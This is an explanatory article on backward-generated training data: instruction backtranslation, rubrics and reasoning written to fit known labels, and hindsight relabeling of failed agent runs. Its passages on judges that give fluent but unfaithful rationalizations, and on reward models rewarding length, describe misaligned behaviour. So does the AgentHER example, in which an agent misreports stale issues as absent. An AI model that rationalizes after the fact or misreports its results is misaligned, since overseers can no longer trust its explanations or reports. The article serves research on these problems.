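# Backward-generated instructions and rationalized labels in synthetic alignment data

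## What does it mean to write an instruction, a criterion or a reason backward?

Synthetic training data is text that a language model writes and developers then use to train a language model, sometimes the same one. Developers use much of it for alignment, the part of training meant to make a model follow instructions and behave as its developers and users intend. In forward generation, a model starts with an instruction or criterion and produces a response or verdict from it, the same order in which people will use the trained model. In backward generation, the response, verdict or answer comes first, and a model then writes an instruction, criterion or reasoning that fits it.

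Backward generation is attractive mostly because existing data is plentiful but incomplete. The web is full of good explanations that nobody wrote in reply to an instruction. Records of people comparing AI responses usually show which response won but not why, and answer keys give answers without the working. Backward generation adds the missing text, but that text is written to fit the outcome, so it may have nothing to do with how the outcome came about. A model trained on it might learn to act on the instructions and criteria it receives. It might also learn to produce text that fits an outcome it reaches in some other way.

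### The training methods involved

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Straight after its initial training on a large body of text, it tends to continue whatever text it receives. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may produce more questions about Germany and Italy, an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to respond to instructions instead. Developers pair instructions (the inputs) with good responses (the targets) and adjust the model to make each response more probable after its instruction. If x is the instruction and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the response, training lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the positions t in the response. The sum usually leaves out the instruction's tokens, so the model learns to produce responses rather than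 to predict what users will ask (Lambert, 2025).

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. The label may come from a person, another language model or an automatic check. This label is relative, so if both responses are wrong, the "chosen" one is only the less bad of the two.

A reward model learns from many such pairs to take a prompt and a response and return a single score, r. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, converts two responses' scores into the probability that one beats the other: P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give each response a 50 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives A about 88 percent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Training raises the score of the response labeled as preferred relative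 to the other. Developers often use the score to train another model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

The formula has no term for the labeler's reasons. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the score stands for whatever aspects of the responses the labeler happened to be using. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) warn in *RewardAnything* that most preference datasets record which response won but not why, so a reward model can learn to reward something that merely correlates with winning, such as length.

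A judge is a language model that compares responses in words. Developers give it grading instructions, a question and two responses, and it typically writes a short explanation followed by a verdict. The grading instructions can include a criterion, which is a written statement of what makes a response better. A list of criteria for one prompt or task is a rubric. Yu and colleagues want reward models to follow written criteria too. Their model computes S(P, Q, X), the score of response X to prompt Q under principle P. The same replies should then score differently for a customer service chatbot that should be brief and a research assistant that should be thorough.

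### The two directions in symbols

Let x again be the instruction and y the response. A forward model represents p(y | x), the probability of a response given an instruction, which is what an assistant computes when someone uses it. A backward model represents p(x | y), the probability of an instruction given a response, so it takes a finished text and predicts what somebody might have asked to get it. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained both from the same base model on the same human-made examples. For the backward model, they used the response as input and the instruction as target.

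Drawing the instruction x first or the response y first yields the same distribution of pairs, since p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y), but only if responses occur in the proportions in which real instructions would elicit them and the backward model estimates p(x | y) correctly. In practice, neither condition quite holds. Web pages differ from what an assistant ought to write, and the backward model picks one of the many instructions a page could answer. The outcome is also available when writing backward but not to a model in use, and this difference matters most for criteria and reasoning.

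### Four kinds of backward-written text

Developers use backward generation to write an instruction for a response, a goal for an attempt, a criterion for a verdict, or reasoning for an answer. The trained model receives the backward-written text as input in some of these cases and must produce it in others.

To write an instruction backward, a model starts from an existing text, such as a web page about repotting a houseplant, and writes an instruction for it, such as "How do I repot a houseplant?" *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu et al., 2023) named this technique. The model being trained receives the generated instruction as input and learns to produce the page. A clumsy instruction therefore teaches it a bad pairing, for instance that a narrow question calls for a full page of text, rather than teaching it to write clumsy instructions.

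Unlike a web page, an attempt has a goal, which it may miss. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates its method with a hockey shot that passes the net on the right. The shot failed, but it would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Hindsight relabeling replaces the attempt's original goal with one it achieved. The policy, the model that chooses the actions, receives the goal as input along with the current state of the world. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does the same with text, rewriting the instruction to match what the model produced and then training the model to produce that output from the new instruction. In the hockey example, at least, the new goal is certainly true of the attempt, since anyone can check where the puck went.

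No such check exists for a criterion written to explain a verdict. In *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), a language model receives a prompt, the responses and their ranking, and writes a rubric to account for the ranking. One model then learns to write the rubric from the prompt alone, and a judge learns to give the verdict with the rubric as input. A criterion that claims a particular user wants something is a preference statement, and it can fit the label perfectly even if it is false about the person who made the choice.

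Reasoning for an answer is text that the trained model must produce. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) take questions that a model got wrong, show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. One example asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. They delete the mark before training, so the model learns to write the reasoning and the answer as though it had received no hint. The correct answer is privileged information, meaning that it is available when the data is written but not when the trained model is used. Zelikman and colleagues call this way of making data "rationalization." Whether a model trained on the data rationalizes in the ordinary sense is a separate question.

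Backward-written text can cause different problems depending on whether it is the model's input or its training target. A model that receives the text as input may learn to ignore it if the rest of the input already predicts the target, because training then does little to make the model use it. If the model must instead produce the text, it learns to imitate sentences whose writer could see the outcome.

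### Two replies and one label

Suppose someone asks why leaves change color in autumn. One reply explains in two sentences that the green pigment breaks down and other pigments show. Another takes four paragraphs to cover the pigments, the shortening days, and why maples turn red and birches yellow. A labeler picks the longer reply and gives no reason. A language model is then given the question, both replies and the label, and asked to state what the user wanted. It writes, "The user wants detail."

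This guess is reasonable, but one label isn't enough to choose between it and other explanations. "The user is studying biology" and "The user wants to know why species differ" would also fit. Or the labeler may only have liked the opening sentence, or taken length as a sign of effort.

Developers can now build a training example for a judge. The input contains the question, the two replies and the statement, and the target is a verdict for the long reply. Because the statement mentions detail, the judge can reach this verdict by comparing the replies for detail, but it can also ignore the statement and choose the longer reply. If the longer reply won in 80 of every 100 training pairs, for example, a judge that always chose the longer reply would get 80 right. The other 20 could still train it to use the statements, since a statement written to fit a short winner will probably mention brevity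 or some other virtue of the short reply. So backward-written criteria can teach a judge to use criteria. But an ordinary preference dataset includes each pair of replies only once, with one label, so the judge never sees the same two replies with the opposite statement.

### The test

Adding the missing case tests whether the verdict depends on the statement. The question and both replies stay the same, but the statement becomes "The user wants a brief answer," and the judge gives a new verdict. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, two examples that differ in one controlled respect. If the judge switches to the short reply, its verdict depended on the statement. Picking the long reply again would show that the choice between detail and brevity made no difference to the verdict, whatever the judge wrote in its explanation.

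Criterion-following means reaching a verdict because of the stated criterion, so that a relevant change to the criterion changes the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that when a judge grades a single response against a rubric, reversing the meaning of the criterion should reverse the verdict if the response stays the same. Post-hoc rationalization means producing reasons that fit an outcome already determined by something else, such as the length of a reply or a label the writer could see.

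A reversal alone is not enough, though. A judge that changed its verdict at any edit whatever would pass the brevity test without having understood a word. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore require two things of a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same under edits that leave the correct verdict alone, and it must change under edits that alter the correct verdict. They prove that neither property implies anything about the other. A judge that always returns the same verdict is perfectly stable and perfectly insensitive, and one that always flips has the opposite profile. Chen and colleagues keep the criterion fixed and edit the item under judgment, but the logic carries over with the roles exchanged. Write J(x, c) for the verdict on a pair of replies x under criterion c:

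- J(x, c) = J(x, c′) if c′ favors the same reply as c, as when "The user wants detail" becomes "The user would like a thorough answer."
- J(x, c) ≠ J(x, c′) if c′ favors the other reply, as when detail becomes brevity.

Whether a change to the criterion is relevant thus depends on the replies as well as the wording. Replacing "detail" with "accuracy" greatly changes the criterion's meaning, but the verdict should stay the same if the long reply is also the more accurate one.

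A judge could pass this test by linking the word "brief" to the lower word count. That is nearly the right way to judge brevity, but it shows little about how the judge would handle accuracy or tact, so one successful reversal does not establish a general ability. A reversal also does not confirm every sentence of the explanation. If the judge writes its own criterion before deciding, the experimenter has to alter that criterion partway through and let the judge continue from the altered text.

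### Why good reasons and a right verdict are not enough

Suppose the judge, under the original statement, writes that the long reply covers pigments, day length and differences between species, that the short one covers only pigments, and that the long reply therefore suits a user who wants detail. All of this is true and the verdict matches the label, but a judge that always picks the longer reply could have written the same paragraph.

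*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In the paper's example, a system has an added component that learns from example explanations how to explain the model's decisions. This training favors plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Criteria and reasoning written to fit a known outcome are produced in much the same way, so they may be plausible without being faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also warns that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive but fail to capture the computations that influenced the output.

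In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) call a judge's explanation rationalized when it persuades people but cites features that did not cause the decision. They test for this by changing something that should not matter, such as a tag naming the kind of system that wrote a summary, while keeping the texts the same. A sound judge should then keep both its ranking and its explanation. A criterion, however, should matter, so a verdict that stays the same when the criterion changes from detail to brevity is a warning sign.

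Matching the label is weaker evidence than it seems that a judge follows the criterion. A model wrote "The user wants detail" to fit the label, so any judge that reproduces the label, for whatever reason, will also appear to agree with the statement. The two judges choose differently only when the statement changes. If it becomes "The user wants a brief answer," the criterion-following judge picks the short reply. The other judge still picks the long one, and may explain fluently that the user values brevity and that the long reply wastes no words.

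## How are instructions written for responses that already exist?

Developers first generated inputs for existing outputs in machine translation. An English-to-German model learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning. These pairs are scarce, but German text on its own is plentiful. In back-translation, developers train a second model to translate German into English, run it over the German text, and train the English-to-German model with the machine-made English as input and the original German as the target. Awkward English does limited harm because the model only learns to write German, and people wrote the German it learns from.

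Li and colleagues applied the idea to instructions, with a web page in place of the German sentence and the missing instruction in place of the English one. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a translation preserves the meaning of the whole sentence, while an instruction leaves most of the response open. An instruction like "Tell me about diamonds" could be answered by thousands of different pages.

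### From web page to training pair

The method needs a small set of ordinary examples to start. Li and colleagues, at Meta, took 3,200 pairs of instructions and top-ranked English responses from Open Assistant, a dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They fine-tuned two copies of Meta's LLaMA model on these seed pairs, one as the backward model and the other to follow instructions.

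The unpaired text came from ClueWeb, a collection of web pages. Li and colleagues split each page into segments, one for the text under each header. They dropped segments that were very short, very long or repetitive, and those under headers such as "advertisement." They sampled about 502,000 of the rest, and the backward model wrote a candidate instruction for each. For a passage about the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts, it wrote "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." This instruction is plausible but fits the passage loosely, since the passage doesn't rank the cuts by popularity and dates the standard emerald cut to the 1940s.

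The instruction-following copy then scored every pair from 1 to 5, writing a brief reason before each score. A 1 meant the response was incomplete, off-topic, promotional or otherwise unsuitable. A 3 meant it was helpful and complete but read like a blog post or personal opinion, and a 5 meant it was a perfect answer from an AI assistant. The scale thus rewards an assistant's tone as well as a good match between instruction and response.

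Li and colleagues fine-tuned a new model on the top-scoring pairs and the seed pairs. They used this model to score all the candidates again, then trained the final model, Humpback, on the 41,821 pairs selected, about 8 percent of the total.

During training, each seed instruction included the sentence "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant," and each web instruction included "Answer with knowledge from web search." These sentences let the model learn from both kinds of text without mixing up their styles. Using both together at test time gave the highest win rate, 66.5 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for a model trained and tested without either.

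### Why more data did not help by itself

These win rates come from AlpacaEval, the standard test, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The 65-billion-parameter version of Humpback won 83.7 percent of the time. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 Open Assistant examples, won 71.8 percent, and LIMA, trained on 1,000 hand-picked examples, won 62.7 percent. In 2023 these were strong results for models that had not learned from the output of a more capable one, though all of these models are now obsolete.

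When Li and colleagues trained a smaller model on unfiltered pairs, adding more pairs did not improve it and sometimes made it worse. Adding more filtered pairs steadily improved it. Filtered web pairs alone did no better than seed pairs, but combining the two produced large gains. Li and colleagues suggest that the seed pairs show what an assistant's answer looks like, while the web pairs widen the range of subjects.

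The filter did not have to be very accurate. One author labeled 250 pairs by hand and judged a fifth of them good. Of the pairs the first scoring model selected, 44 percent were good, and it found only 9 percent of all the good ones. Li and colleagues used the second model for their final selection, though only 52 percent of the pairs it selected were good and it found 44 percent of the good ones. For GPT-4, the same two figures were 88 and 92 percent.

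A model can win more comparisons without giving more correct answers. Li and colleagues present one example as an improvement in mathematical reasoning, although both models get it wrong. The question asks for the average speed of a man who jogs twice around a three-mile course, in 20 minutes the first time and 25 the second. The correct answer is 8 miles per hour, but the model trained only on seed pairs answered 4 and the one trained with web pairs answered 13.33.

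Humpback also failed at requests with precise requirements, such as a sentence in which every word starts with Y, or a cat drawn in text characters. Ordinary web pages seldom look like answers to such requests. Later methods addressed both problems, some by repairing the responses and others by making the instructions more demanding.

### Repairing the response

Nguyen and colleagues added a rewriting step, which is why they call their method back-and-forth translation. After the backward model writes an instruction for a page, Llama-2-70B-chat, which already follows instructions, rewrites the page as an answer to it. They prompt it to copy text where possible and to try not to add facts. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 51,200 pairs won 87.4 percent of its AlpacaEval comparisons when the pages were filtered but not rewritten, 90.5 percent when they were rewritten but not filtered,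 and 91.7 percent when they were both filtered and rewritten.

The rewriting model might have ignored the page and written what it would have written anyway. To check, Nguyen and colleagues used MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. Two samples of the chat model's own answers scored 0.96 against each other. Raw web pages scored 0.03 against those answers and rewritten pages scored 0.34, so the rewritten text kept a good deal from the web.

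*REInstruct* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2024) selects pages more carefully before rewriting them. It looks for pages with four to ten paragraphs that open with a command or an "-ing" verb, which favors how-to guides. A rewriting model then answers the generated instruction, using the page as a reading-comprehension passage. The researchers trained this model on about 4,000 examples written by ChatGPT, which sometimes replied that the page didn't contain enough information. They kept those refusals in the training data, so the model also learned to reject pages that don't fit their instructions.

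*DoG-Instruct* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model to read a document and write both the instruction and the response, leaving out the parts of the document that are of no use. For most of the training examples, GPT-4 blended an existing instruction and response into an artificial document, and the model learned to recover the pair. The researchers checked 50 examples from each of several datasets. The response followed the instruction in 96 percent of the DoG-Instruct examples but in only 48 percent of those from an unofficial copy of Humpback's data.

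DoG-Instruct also tested plain back-translation on the same documents, and the trained model's win rate fell from 53.1 to 5.9 percent. The drop is so large partly because the documents, which included court opinions, scientific papers and material from GitHub, make poor answers as they stand. The model trained on the unofficial Humpback data, which came from web pages, had a win rate of 41.0 percent. Length may also have helped DoG-Instruct, since its model's responses averaged 1,149 tokens and the Humpback model's averaged 755.

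### Adding constraints

Requests often include constraints, such as a word limit, a format or a style. The forward way to build training data for such requests is to add constraints to an instruction and ask a strong model to respond. But even strong models miss some constraints, so some responses in the training data don't follow their instructions.

*Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (Qi, Peng et al., 2024) starts with a finished response and lists constraints it already meets. The responses come from existing instruction datasets, are longer than 300 words, and in many cases were written by other models. Llama3-70B-Instruct proposes constraints and then checks each one against the response. Short scripts produce six other types of constraint, including length, keywords and punctuation. For length, the script counts the words and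 picks a range that includes the count. Each instruction gets six to eight constraints, and the resulting dataset, Crab, has 13,500 examples.

The researchers found another advantage of writing the response before the constraints. They asked Llama3-70B-Instruct to respond to 100 instructions, with and without their constraints, and GPT-4o rated the constrained responses as less engaging and less coherent. Writing the response first avoids this loss of quality.

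IFEval tests instruction-following with 541 instructions whose requirements a script can verify. A model trained on Crab scored 54.5 percent, and one trained on data from instruction backtranslation scored 52.7 percent. The Crab model did much worse than a model trained on forward-generated data on style constraints, such as writing like Shakespeare. Constraints written from existing responses can only describe styles that those responses already have, and most of these responses had an ordinary style.

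A response may also meet many constraints that the model being trained would have met without being told. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *CAIR*, look for the ones it would miss. Their method, AIR, works in rounds:

1. A large "guidance" model writes an instruction for a web document and tidies the document into the form of a response.
2. The smaller model being trained responds to the instruction.
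3. The guidance model compares this response with the document and names something the response lacks. If the document has numbered sections and the response does not, for instance, it might ask for numbered sections.
4. The new constraint joins the instruction, and steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to five times in all.

AIR writes the instruction from an existing document. In the last step, the guidance model writes a new response to the full instruction, and this response replaces the document as the training target. Liu and colleagues argue that even a tidied document makes a poor target, because nobody revised it with the constraints in mind.

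FollowBench instructions carry up to five constraints, and a response must meet them all. A version of Llama-3-8B that already followed instructions scored 41.0 percent on the benchmark. Further training on plain back-translated data cut this to 21.2 percent, while back-and-forth data raised it to 44.7 and AIR to 50.7. With a Qwen model that started at 47.7 percent, back-and-forth data lowered the score slightly, to 45.3, and AIR raised it to 59.1. By 2025, then, training on raw web pages could make a model worse if it already had decent instruction training.

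### Turning harmful text into preference pairs

*SAFER-INSTRUCT* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023) uses existing text as examples of what a model should avoid, unlike the methods so far, which use it as something to imitate. Training a model to refuse harmful requests takes preference pairs in which the rejected response is harmful, and strong models tend to refuse to write those. Shi and colleagues therefore collected hate speech, sexual content, posts about self-harm and advice on illegal acts from the internet. They used a backward model, trained on reversed ChatGPT conversations, to write an instruction that could have produced each text. GPT-4 then discarded any instruction that was safe to answer.

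Each pair used the harmful text as the losing response and either an answer from GPT-4, which also checked its own answers, or a fixed apology, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that," as the winning one. About 22,000 texts yielded 10,254 pairs. One author examined 200 of them and found that 96 percent were valid in every part.

Shi and colleagues trained Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, on some of these pairs. GPT-4 judged 39.6 percent of the original model's responses to test prompts safe. This rose to 85.9 percent after training with GPT-4's winning responses and to 95.0 percent with the fixed apology. Beaver, an Alpaca model trained on safety preferences from human labelers, scored 69.9 percent. But a third of the test prompts came from Shi and colleagues' own data, and on those Beaver scored 25.7 percent and the apology-trained model 96.7 percent. The two models were about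 level on the other two sets, where Beaver scored 96.3 and 87.7 percent and the apology-trained model scored 94.7 and 93.7 percent.

When the winning response is fixed, a model could learn to prefer the apology without reading the request. The training mix reduced this risk because half of it consisted of ordinary requests, each with a helpful answer as the winner and a randomly picked winning response from the safety data as the loser. The same apology won after harmful requests and lost after harmless ones, so the model had to use the request to tell which response was better. The trained model scored slightly higher than the original Alpaca on a test of general helpfulness.

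### Why a rough instruction can be good enough

All of these methods except Safer-Instruct train a model to produce a response from a generated instruction. Because the loss is computed only on the response, an oddly phrased instruction doesn't teach the model to write that way. By contrast, when a model invents an instruction and answers it, any factual mistake in the answer becomes part of the training target.

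The DoG-Instruct check by Chen and colleagues gives some evidence of this difference. They looked up the claims in 50 sampled responses from each dataset and found factual errors in 12 percent of both the DoG-Instruct and the Humpback examples, compared with 18 and 22 percent in two datasets that models had written without source documents. However, the gap between 12 and 18 percent is only three examples.

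The instruction also doesn't need to fit perfectly. Over thousands of pairs, a model can learn that a question about houseplants calls for text about houseplants, even if many of the questions don't quite match their responses. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, but the model learns consistent errors, such as answering narrow questions with long, rambling pages.

### A pair that goes wrong

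One example from Nguyen and colleagues began as a web page about the Chicago Symphony Orchestra. The page opens with congratulations to the conductor Bernard Haitink on an award from *Gramophone* magazine and a notice of his April 2016 concerts. It then describes the orchestra's first trip to the Soviet Union and Hungary, led by Georg Solti in November 1990, and two recordings from the tour. The backward model generated a question about when the orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe and whether it made any recordings there.

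The question fits only the second half of the page, and the filter gave the pair a 1. The rewriting model was prompted to give an answer without extraneous information. It moved the answer to the front but kept the news about Haitink as a second paragraph, about 60 of the 160 words. A dataset made by rewriting without filtering could include this pair.

The source page still supplied the correct facts, along with the irrelevant ones. When the same chat model answered the question without the page, it dated the tour to 1971 and described recordings that don't match those on the page, including one that supposedly won a Grammy.

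Training lowers the loss on all 160 words. Nothing in the question makes the Haitink paragraph more likely, so the model can reduce the loss on that paragraph only by memorizing it or by becoming more inclined to add loosely related news after an answer. Thousands of such pairs could make the model add such news habitually, though a single pair would have little effect.

Scripts like those of Qi and colleagues, if applied to this response, might add three constraints to the question: use between 140 and 180 words, include the word "Gramophone," and use at least one comma. The response meets all three, so a check would find nothing wrong. The second constraint makes the Haitink paragraph look relevant, though nobody curious about the tour would ask for that word.

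How much a model can learn from a constraint c depends on how much c helps predict the response y, measured by log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x). This is close to zero for a constraint to include a comma, because nearly any response as long as y has one. Requiring the word "gramophone" does help predict the response, but it only teaches the model to include a requested keyword, a real but narrow skill. AIR comes closer to selecting useful constraints because it looks for what the model's own response lacks. Suri instead contrasts the true instruction with a corrupted one.

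### Better instructions or better responses?

A model trained on one of these datasets may improve because it follows instructions more closely or because it has better text to imitate. Some experiments vary one part of the data at a time, which helps separate the two explanations.

| Experiment | Held fixed | Varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| REInstruct, Chen and colleagues | Seed pairs and generated instructions | Responses: raw pages, answers from a seed-trained model, or rewritten pages | 49.2, 59.8 and 63.8 percent wins (61.7 with seed pairs alone) |
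| Back-and-forth, Nguyen and colleagues | Generated instructions | Responses: the chat model's own answers, or rewritten pages | 87.6 and 90.2 percent wins |
| Back-and-forth, Nguyen and colleagues | The model that writes the responses | Source of the instructions | Human-written instructions did best, then back-translated ones, then those from the Alpaca and Self-Instruct datasets |
| AIR, Liu and colleagues | Base model and method | Rounds of added constraints: none, one or three | 46.4, 49.8 and 54.5 percent on FollowBench |

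The REInstruct results show how much the response text matters. Replacing raw pages with rewritten ones raised the win rate by almost 15 points with the instructions unchanged. Pairing the same instructions with answers from a seed-trained model did slightly worse than using no generated data, so the additional instructions did not help by themselves in that experiment. Part of the gain from rewriting presumably came from ChatGPT's examples, which taught the rewriter what a good answer looks like.

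REInstruct also rebuilt Humpback's filtered method with a smaller model and a different web corpus, C4. It scored 49.2 percent, well below the seed pairs alone, whereas Li and colleagues had found that adding filtered pages helped. A weak filter is more likely to be the main cause than the corpus. When Nguyen and colleagues compared corpora using a 70-billion-parameter model as the filter, C4 came out only 1.2 points behind ClueWeb.

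Some of the advantage of rewriting may also come from how AlpacaEval measures quality. A later version corrects for GPT-4's preference for long answers and compares against a much stronger model. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, rewritten pages led the chat model's own answers by 1.1 points before the length correction and 0.1 after it. The margin also depends on the judge. On larger datasets, rewriting beat filtering by less than a point after the correction with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and by almost four points with Claude 3 Opus.

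Instructions make a difference when the responses are good. In the second experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama-2-70B-chat answered every instruction, so only the instructions differed between datasets. Human-written instructions still gave better results after the researchers matched them for length. In the AIR experiment, the base model scored 34.9 percent before this training. Training on the first instructions, which had no added constraints, raised the score by 11.5 points, and three rounds of constraints raised it by another 8. The 8-point gain is the better estimate of what the constraints contributed, but it also includes any effect of the new responses that the guidance model wrote to match them.

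AlpacaEval compares the overall quality of responses, so a model could win by writing well about roughly the right subject. Gains on IFEval and FollowBench are stronger evidence of instruction-following because these benchmarks check specific requirements. But a model that always writes short answers will satisfy "use fewer than 300 words" even if it ignores the limit, so the test also needs prompts that require more than 300 words.

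## How does hindsight relabeling turn a failed attempt into a training example?

Hindsight relabeling replaces the goal an attempt missed with one it reached. Unlike instruction backtranslation, which grew out of machine translation, it comes from robotics, where most early attempts fail but what they achieved instead is usually easy to measure.

### Replaying an attempt with a different goal

Andrychowicz and colleagues explain the problem with a simple game. The player gets a row of n bits and has to turn it into a target row by flipping one bit at a time. Every move scores −1 until the row matches the target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so a program that starts with random moves almost never finds the target. Its failed attempts all get the same score, so it can't learn from them which moves are better.

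Their method, hindsight experience replay (HER), makes use of these failures:

1. Pick a goal and a starting state, and let the policy act until the attempt ends.
2. Store every step of the attempt together with the goal and the reward.
3. Pick another goal that the attempt did achieve. The simplest choice is the state in which it ended.
4. Store the same steps again with the new goal, and recompute the rewards as though this had been the goal all along.
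5. Train on a random sample of the stored steps, under both old and new goals.

The fourth step works because the goal affects which actions the policy picks but not the effects of those actions. A puck hit at a certain angle travels the same way whatever the player was aiming at. The method also needs a rule that finds, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies. When a robot arm pushes a box across a table, the new goal is where the box ends up.

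HER learns from the failed attempt through Q-learning rather than by imitating it. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a, g), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s when the goal is g, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. HER stores each step with at least two goals, and the reward often differs between them, so the program must use the goal to predict the reward. The program solved the game with up to 13 bits without the additional goals, and easily solved it with up to 50 when they were included.

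### Storing a wrong answer under a request for one

In Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, Zhang and colleagues replace the goal with an instruction. A language model answers questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem," and a script compares each answer with the answer key. The script keeps the instruction if the answer is right and changes it to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" if the answer is wrong.

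Let p be the instruction, q the question and o the model's output. The new instruction p\* is p if o does what p asks, and the opposite of p if it doesn't. The model trains on (p\*, q, o) by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with o as the target. It alternates between answering new batches of questions and training on the relabeled results. The script doesn't relabel instructions in the final test.

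A wrong answer carries less information than a right one. If a question has three options, learning that one is wrong still leaves two. The model also has to connect the two instructions, so that an answer it finds likely under "wrong" becomes less likely under "correct." Zhang and colleagues therefore added a contrastive term to the loss:

−log [ P(oᵢ | qᵢ, pᵢ) / Σₖ P(oᵢ | qₖ, pₖ) ]

This term trains the model to make each output more likely after its own question and instruction than after the other question-instruction pairs in the batch. Zhang and colleagues added it to stop the model from giving the same output whatever the instruction. Most of the other pairs also have a different question, though, so the term only partly isolates the effect of the instruction.

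On 12 reasoning tasks from BIG-bench, a large set of language-model tests, hindsight relabeling raised the average score of FLAN-T5-large, a small model from 2022, from 27 to 68 percent. Training only on the model's own correct answers gave 56 percent, standard reinforcement learning 35, and ordinary fine-tuning on the answer key 64. The comparison with training only on correct answers is the most informative about relabeling, because both methods used the same code and settings. More than half of the 12-point gap between them came from two tasks about tracking objects as five or seven people swap them. The model seldom got these right at first, so it had few correct answers to train on.

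Relabeling did little for sorting words alphabetically, where the model scored 3.4 percent, compared with 24.7 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. There are so many possible orderings that ruling one out hardly helps. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the idea is still in use. Inoculation prompting also trains on bad outputs under instructions that ask for them, although its purpose is to keep the bad behavior out of ordinary use.

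### New goals for failed agent runs

A language agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, for example by using a browser or calling software tools. When it fails, there is no existing label for what it achieved instead, so another model has to read the record of the run and describe what the agent achieved.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels failed runs in four stages. The first sorts the failures and discards runs with serious faults, such as invented observations. The second lists what the agent actually found or did. In the third, GPT-4o-mini uses this list to write a new request that the run would fully satisfy, and states its confidence. A different model, Qwen2.5-72B, then compares the request with the full run. Both models' confidence must reach a set threshold, and GPT-4o-mini gets up to three tries. The last stage turns the accepted pairs of requests and runs into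 training data.

However, if no request passes both models, the published algorithm can fall back on one that only the first model has rated, with the threshold lowered to 80 percent of its usual value.

Ding collected 3,000 failed runs on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites such as shops and forums, and gave new goals to 2,144 of them. The whole process cost about three dollars. Trained on 500 successful runs alone, Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.8 percent of 200 separate test tasks. Adding the relabeled failures raised this to 26.5 percent. GPT-4o went from 22.3 to 29.9 percent. On ToolBench, which tests the use of online tools, four models gained between 7.6 and 11.4 points.

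Part of this gain doesn't depend on the new goals matching the runs. When Ding gave the failed runs random goals, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 20.4 percent, 2.6 points more than with successes alone. Presumably the model learns something about operating websites from any run. The other 6.1 points came from goals that matched the runs and the rest of the procedure.

AgentHER also builds preference pairs that match the same run with two different goals. The run with its new goal is preferred, and the run with its original goal is rejected. This trains the model to assign a run a higher probability after a goal the run achieved than after one it missed. Leaving these pairs out lowered performance by 2.5 points.

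### When both judges agree and the pair is still wrong

Three annotators examined 137 of the WebArena pairs that both models had accepted and found 97.1 percent valid. Of 169 pairs that a single model had accepted, 94.1 percent were valid.

One of Ding's worked examples looks like a bad pair. The original request was for the user's open issues on a software project, limited to those with no update in the last 30 days. The agent retrieved 11 open issues. A filter then found 8 with recent updates, and the agent reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found." But if 8 of the 11 were recent, the other 3 were the stale issues the user wanted.

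The new goal asks for all the user's open issues, with their labels and dates. Both models accepted it, with confidence scores of 0.86 and 0.91, because all 11 issues appear in the record. In the paper's summary, the agent's final answer mentions only 8. A model trained on this pair could learn to leave issues out when someone asks for all of them.

In both examples Ding describes, the new goal is roughly the old one without the condition that caused the failure. In the second, a search for an Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a Michelin star, a vegan menu and late Sunday hours became a search for the best-rated one with a vegan menu. Pairs like these give a model more practice at what the agent could already do, but no example of how to handle the harder request.

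### Running the agent again

In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025), a model summarizes the failed run and writes a new task that fits what the agent did. Instead of reusing the failed run, the agent attempts the new task from the beginning, and a grader marks that attempt. About half of the original failures led to a pass.

BREW leaves the agent's weights unchanged and uses a model to turn graded runs into written advice, which the agent looks up while it works. The advice covers what to do, based on runs that passed, and what to avoid, based on runs that failed.

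| Benchmark and model | No advice | Advice from ordinary runs | With relabeled tasks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer use), o3 | 53.3 | 56.8 | 61.7 |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 65.8 | 68.3 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service), o4-mini | 56.6 | 59.1 | 62.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench, o4-mini | 44.3 | 46.8 | 48.5 |

These gains came from very little data. The advice for OSWorld drew on 20 training tasks, and the researchers relabeled only about ten failures. Building the advice with relabeling took about 40 percent more model calls, so the additional practice may account for some of the improvement.

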